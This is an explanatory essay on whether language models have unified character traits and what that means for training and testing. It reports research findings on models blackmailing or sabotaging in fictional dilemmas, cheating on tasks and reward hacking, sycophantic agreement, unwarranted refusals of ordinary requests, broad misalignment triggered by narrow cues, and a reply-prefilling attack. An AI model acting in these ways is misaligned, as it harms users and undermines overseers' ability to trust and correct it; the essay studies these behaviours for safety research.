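Checking models' self-descriptions against an AI judge may make them look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If the difference is real, language models may share an idea of a good assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

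The questions and the behaviour in this comparison concerned the same qualities but different situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, the user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings. The researchers asked 25 models for advice on these dilemmas, and asked how far the models agreed with the original statements, reworded to describe the advice they give.

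For this comparison they used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, so that models could not just follow a social norm. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results are not quite contradictory, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to 50 per cent of dilemmas, and people were divided on these dilemmas too. Models with higher ratings for a trait often did not show more of it in their advice, which is a more serious problem for the self-reports. In a summary of the study under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) say only that the results suggest "potential limitations" in self-reports.

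### How agents behave at work

Researchers can study models' traits from records of their work, without asking them questions. Zhao and colleagues analysed 27,803 records of 80 models acting as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. They measured 318 features of each record, including how often the agent stated a plan and how often it used words such as "please". They then adjusted the results for the task and for the software that connected each model to its tools.

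The researchers kept a feature only if it passed three tests in turn. First, it had to be repeatable when the same model did the same kind of task, which left 179 features. Second, it had to distinguish models in a similar way across tasks, which left 118. Third, it had to vary enough between models, which left 79. About a third of the repeatable features therefore failed to carry over from one kind of task to another. This resembles the finding that punctual students were hardly more likely than others to have tidy rooms.

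Separate factor analyses of actions and language gave six factors:

| Factor | What a high score means | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | 43% of actions |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | 35% of actions |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences, whatever their length | 28% of language |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | 19% of language |
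| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive interjections | 17% of language |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | 7% of language |

The trait names are broader than what the study measured. An agent labelled "responsible" could still delete the wrong files. The shares of variance are also higher than they would be for agents' behaviour in general, because the researchers had already discarded task-specific habits. Some of the remaining features overlap by design. An agent that plans at almost every step will also tend to plan after each evaluation, and the study counts these as separate features.

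The six factors correlated only weakly with how the models described themselves. The average absolute correlation with self-reported Big Five scores was 0.11, and the correlation between "energetic" and extraversion, the most obvious pair, was 0.07.

They were more closely related to when a model came out. Newer models were more planful (0.42) and much less "responsible" (−0.68). Zhao and colleagues suspect that developers now train models to carry out tasks tersely, without the conversational style of earlier ones. A factor that separates models may therefore partly reflect industry-wide changes in training, just as the general factor may partly reflect how much effort each company makes.

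### The human hierarchy as a template

There is good evidence that models have the lowest level of the human trait hierarchy, which consists of specific responses to specific situations. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, most models given the same dilemma 20 times made the same recommendation more than 90 per cent of the time, even when people were evenly divided. The questionnaire studies show that a model's situation includes everything earlier in the conversation.

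There is also evidence for habits, the next level up, since 118 of the features that Zhao and colleagues measured distinguished models across different tasks. These studies did not test whether a model's habits are traits in their own right, as Mõttus and colleagues found for people. One could test this with Petrova and Burden's scenarios, for example by subtracting the general factor from each model's privacy score and checking whether the remainder predicts how the model handles new privacy scenarios.

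Whether models' traits have facets is mostly untested. Petrova and Burden sorted their 37 behaviours into six categories for convenience, rather than deriving the categories from the scores. Human conscientiousness includes both making plans and thinking before acting, but the analysis of agents needed a separate factor for each. This is a hint that even if models have facets, those facets may not group together as they do in humans.

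The Big Five are a poor template for language models' traits. They have little connection with how agents behave or with the factors in Contreras's questionnaire, and the first dimension of the trait map combines three of them. Models may well have other traits that are equally broad. So far, training experiments have produced three factors, self-descriptions five, and agents' records six, with little in common among the three lists. Because the lists come from different kinds of evidence, it is too early to choose among them.

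The evidence for a general factor at the top of the trait hierarchy is strong numerically but hard to interpret. Differences in capability and developers' effort may explain the factor in models, much as a wish to look good may explain the general factor in people. Such differences between models can't explain the first dimension in Lu and colleagues' map, because it appears within single models, but that dimension describes traits the models were told to portray.

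Describing models also requires some traits that human questionnaires don't cover. Taubenfeld and colleagues discarded 99 of 260 statements from human questionnaires, such as one about sweating when anxious, because they had no counterpart in giving advice. Human questionnaires also have no items on adding unrequested disclaimers, putting an operator's instructions ahead of a user's, or staying in character as an assistant.

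Robustness, which covers resisting attempts to make a model misbehave, is probably the most important addition. It was the weakest of the six categories for 14 of the 24 models Petrova and Burden tested, including the best three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.88 for safety but 4.03 for robustness. People's principles can also give way under pressure, but some attacks on models have no human equivalent. In one, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model has to continue from there.

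## Consequences for training and testing

Developers can draw different conclusions from a sample of a model's behaviour depending on whether a trait such as caution is unified, clustered or a bundle.

If the model's caution is unified, training it on a few hundred demonstrations of care with dangerous chemicals may also make it more careful with files. Likewise, training it on one batch of reckless answers could weaken all its precautions. Neither effect is certain, because fine-tuning might change only the weights that lead from one track into the shared basis, as in the alarm example.

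If caution is a bundle of separate dispositions, developers have to train every track separately, including tracks nobody has thought of. The advantage is that a fault in one track doesn't spread to the others, so a model that picked up the habit of deleting files without asking would still refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

With a clustered trait, the effect of training depends on what connects the tracks. If a persona connects them, developers should choose training answers that reveal the persona they want and watch for answers that would suit a different one. Insecure code that the user didn't request, for example, would suit a malicious programmer. If the tracks go together only because graders rewarded them all, training with new graders who have other priorities could separate them. The connections can also be unwelcome, as when training for cooperation made models more willing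 to comply with harmful requests.

### Training a whole character

Character training relies on behaviours changing together. Developers describe the character they want and train the model to adopt it, instead of demonstrating every behaviour separately. AI companies have not published their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released an open version in *Open Character Training*. For each of 11 characters, such as "loving" or "sarcastic", they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and the researchers trained three small models to give answers more like those than like their usual ones. Each small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

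In a trait-choosing test like the one Krishna and colleagues used, models trained for the loving character chose traits such as arrogance less often, although the statements described only desirable behaviour. The training also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

Some traits' scores had to fall in this test, because one trait gains points only when another loses them. The drop in the opposites of the trained traits is more informative, because it suggests that the models learned a character and not just a list of habits. However, the test mostly measures how a model talks. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. A model could keep the same tone in every conversation and still be cautious about chemicals but not about files.

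*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about conduct. The OpenAI researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 good traits, including honesty and avoiding unnecessary risk. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independently designed tests. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

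When the researchers kept the original mixture of conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant gains on the ten tests they checked, so the subject matter of the conversations does not explain the improvement. It is hard to see why rewarding good conduct about health would reduce cheating in code if good conduct were a bundle of separate traits. But the reward was for beneficial behaviour in general, so the experiment is better evidence that good conduct spreads between subjects than that one trait brings others with it. One drawback of training on all 15 traits was that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent.

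That training may also have limited the effect of later harmful training. After further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general test of alignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. Their scores on a test of medical answers fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35, so the harm spread less beyond medicine in the model with the beneficial training. But this comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

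### Actions and reasons

Some kinds of training generalise more widely than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone or sabotage research to achieve a goal. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

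Training on conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice matched the best results from the fictional dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although giving advice looks quite different from acting alone with access to a company's email. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

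The persona selection model offers a natural explanation. Many kinds of character might decline to blackmail someone on a particular occasion, including one that fears being caught. Far fewer would give a thoughtful account of why blackmail is wrong, so an answer with reasons is stronger evidence about the assistant's character. If this is right, demonstrating the act alone mainly trains one track, while giving the reasons affects whatever connects that track to the others.

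Earlier training also influences how far a model generalizes from later training, and in what direction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen.

Character training has limits even when it works. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that one model needed more than about 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) before it improved, and that all the models became more likely to prefer short-term rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that character-trained models still learned to break their rules when later training rewarded it, although they continued to cheat less than the original model on one test.

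### Stopping a lesson from spreading

Training data often teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit. Inoculation prompting is one way to keep the skill and lose the habit. Developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

In a simple experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

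They then tried this on three narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misconduct, but the models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

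In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method in a way that also tests whether sycophancy is one trait. They trained a small model on answers that praised the user and confirmed the user's solution to a maths problem. The solutions in the training data were always right, but the model also learned to confirm wrong ones. Training prompts stating that the solution was correct mostly reduced this false agreement. Prompts requesting praise made the model praise users less, but most of them did not reduce false agreement, and some increased it. This result supports Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement are separate, and it does not rely on activation directions.

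A practical weakness is that developers have to know about a bad habit to name it, and if they name only one of its tracks, the model may still learn another. Small differences in wording also matter. Telling the model to "behave" as if the solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

Despite these weaknesses, developers already use the method. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it only partly prevents cheating during reinforcement learning.

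Concept ablation changes the model's activations instead of its prompts. Researchers remove a chosen direction or subspace throughout fine-tuning, so that the model cannot use it to fit the training data. Nadaf removed the persona subspace this way, which blocked the narrow lesson along with the broad misconduct. That would be a serious drawback if a developer wanted the narrow lesson. Inoculation preserved the narrow habits in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used different models and data, so the results do not show which method is better.

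### Broad misconduct with a narrow trigger

An inoculated model may still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Harmless instructions, such as one telling the model to be as truth-seeking as possible, then brought back the broad misconduct. The same instructions did not cause it in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

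The researchers also returned to the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as before. But 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said that the user was preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent. In GPT-4.1, at least, having users request the insecure code for teaching had confined the misaligned answers to certain contexts without fully preventing them.

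Mixing bad data with good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. They trained another model on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of that model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had to write its answers in a code template.

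These models misbehave in many ways, but only in response to a narrow range of prompts. A model may misbehave when a user says they are bored on a fishing trip. The user has not asked for a recipe, so the model is doing more than repeating its training answers, but the prompt still has to relate to the sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas". If so, a model could have a fairly unified bad character in one context and a fairly unified good one in the rest, and a single verdict on its character would be wrong for both.

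Researchers have partly reduced this problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the inoculated ones, and the unwanted trait leaked less into other contexts in all 36 comparisons. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) introduces the warning earlier in training, but cues resembling the warning still raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

### Habits that follow the wording

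Ordinary post-training can also tie behaviour to accidental cues. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, and a model may learn whatever happens to distinguish one dataset from the rest. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd habits of the open model Tülu 3 to such cues.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to correct these, but it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question took the same form. Removing these examples or adding questions about true inventions made this error less common. Similarly, the word "elucidate" appeared mainly in a collection of programming tasks, and the model sometimes answered language questions containing the word with computer code.

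Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for such failures and ran it on leading models of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. All 75 prompts that the search selected for Sonnet 4.5 produced unwarranted refusals, as did all 75 for GPT-5.1, but only one of the 75 for Claude Opus 4.5 did. These figures show how easily a search can find failures, not how often users encounter them. Most of the failures were not flukes, since they persisted when the prompts were reworded.

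A refusal triggered by the word "invoice" looks like caution but does not make harm less likely. This suggests a general objection to character training. Words like "cautious" and "honest" describe patterns in human behaviour, and the effects of training may spread along quite different lines, such as the form of a question or the vocabulary of a dataset. For example, Tan and colleagues used one dataset to train a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became broadly misaligned, even though no ordinary trait word covers both bad taste in music and ill will towards humanity.

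Anthropic's experience suggests that good behaviour can also depend on accidental cues. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools irrelevant to the requests substantially reduced misconduct in tests where Claude acted alone. Claude's good conduct had presumably depended partly on whether a situation looked like a chat.

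Defenders of character training can reply that models learned to write from human texts, in which traits do go together. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that characters learned from advice on one subject appeared in advice on others, though a sycophantic character carried over more strongly than an evil one. The health experiment at OpenAI also supports this reply. Human trait words therefore seem to provide a reasonable first guess about how training will spread, but developers should check the guess for each trait, using prompts that differ from the training data in format and vocabulary as well as subject.

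### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer wants to rank several models by their overall conduct. The formula that gave the reliability of averages for children's honesty tests, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also applies here. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.54, the average that Petrova and Burden found between behaviours when they identified their general factor, five tests have a reliability of

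(5 × 0.54) / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 ≈ 0.85

If tests of a trait correlate with each other at only 0.2, close to what Hartshorne and May found, a developer needs about 23 of them to get a combined score with a reliability of about 0.85.

OpenAI's results suggest that the number of tests needed may be higher still. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests, with separate scores for cheating, scheming, factual accuracy, sycophancy and other behaviours. The average correlation between tests was 0.107. At that correlation, reaching a reliability of 0.85 takes about 48 tests.

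The researchers conclude that different kinds of good conduct may share underlying factors. The largest component gives this some support, as it accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance, more than the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. But at a correlation of 0.107, one test accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in another, so a developer could not infer much about a model's sycophancy from its score for cheating.

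The gap between 0.107 and 0.54 has several possible explanations. Differences in developers' effort may have inflated Petrova and Burden's figure, but could not have inflated that of Jagadeesh and colleagues, who compared models from one company. Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests also varied more in format and grading. Finally, their average includes some strong correlations, such as those between their combined score for good traits and tests of factual accuracy (0.85) and deception (0.84). Some tests are therefore nearly interchangeable while many others are only weakly related, which is more like several clusters than one trait.

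The corresponding problem for training is how many separate requirements a model must learn from before it does well on the rest. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats this problem mathematically, and any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the requirements the model learned from relate to the others.

### Why an average can hide one failing track

A reliable average ranks models consistently, but it does not show that every track is safe. To judge that, a developer needs the model's failure rate on each track.

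Suppose the cautious model passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of doing so. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This holds only if the trials are drawn independently from the situations that matter, so 300 rewordings of one request would not support this conclusion.

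If caution is so unified that one failure rate applies to every track, 300 trials are enough for all of them. If it consists of 20 unrelated tracks, 300 trials provide only 15 per track, and 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. To get the 1 per cent bound on each track, the developer needs 300 trials per track, or 6,000 in all. To be 95 per cent confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the developer needs nearly 600 trials per track, or about 12,000 in all.

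An average over the 20 tracks could easily hide a serious fault, as the overall score did in the earlier caution test. If the model behaves well 99 per cent of the time on 19 tracks and 40 per cent of the time on the last, deleting files, its average is still 96 per cent. In a milder example from OpenAI's results, beneficial training raised scores by an average of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 tests, but the model became significantly worse on three of them.

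Rare cues are harder to catch than weak tracks, because developers may not know to count them separately. Suppose one test question in 100 mentions the sea, and the model trained on poisoned fish recipes misbehaves on 8.7 per cent of those questions and never on the others. A 300-question test would include three that mention it. The model would pass all three about 76 per cent of the time (0.913³), and the developer would record a perfect score.

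Training on situations that resemble a test makes the test score even less informative about other tracks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas like those in the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas. Developers can get a more informative score by keeping some whole tracks, such as everything to do with deleting files, out of training and then testing the model on them.
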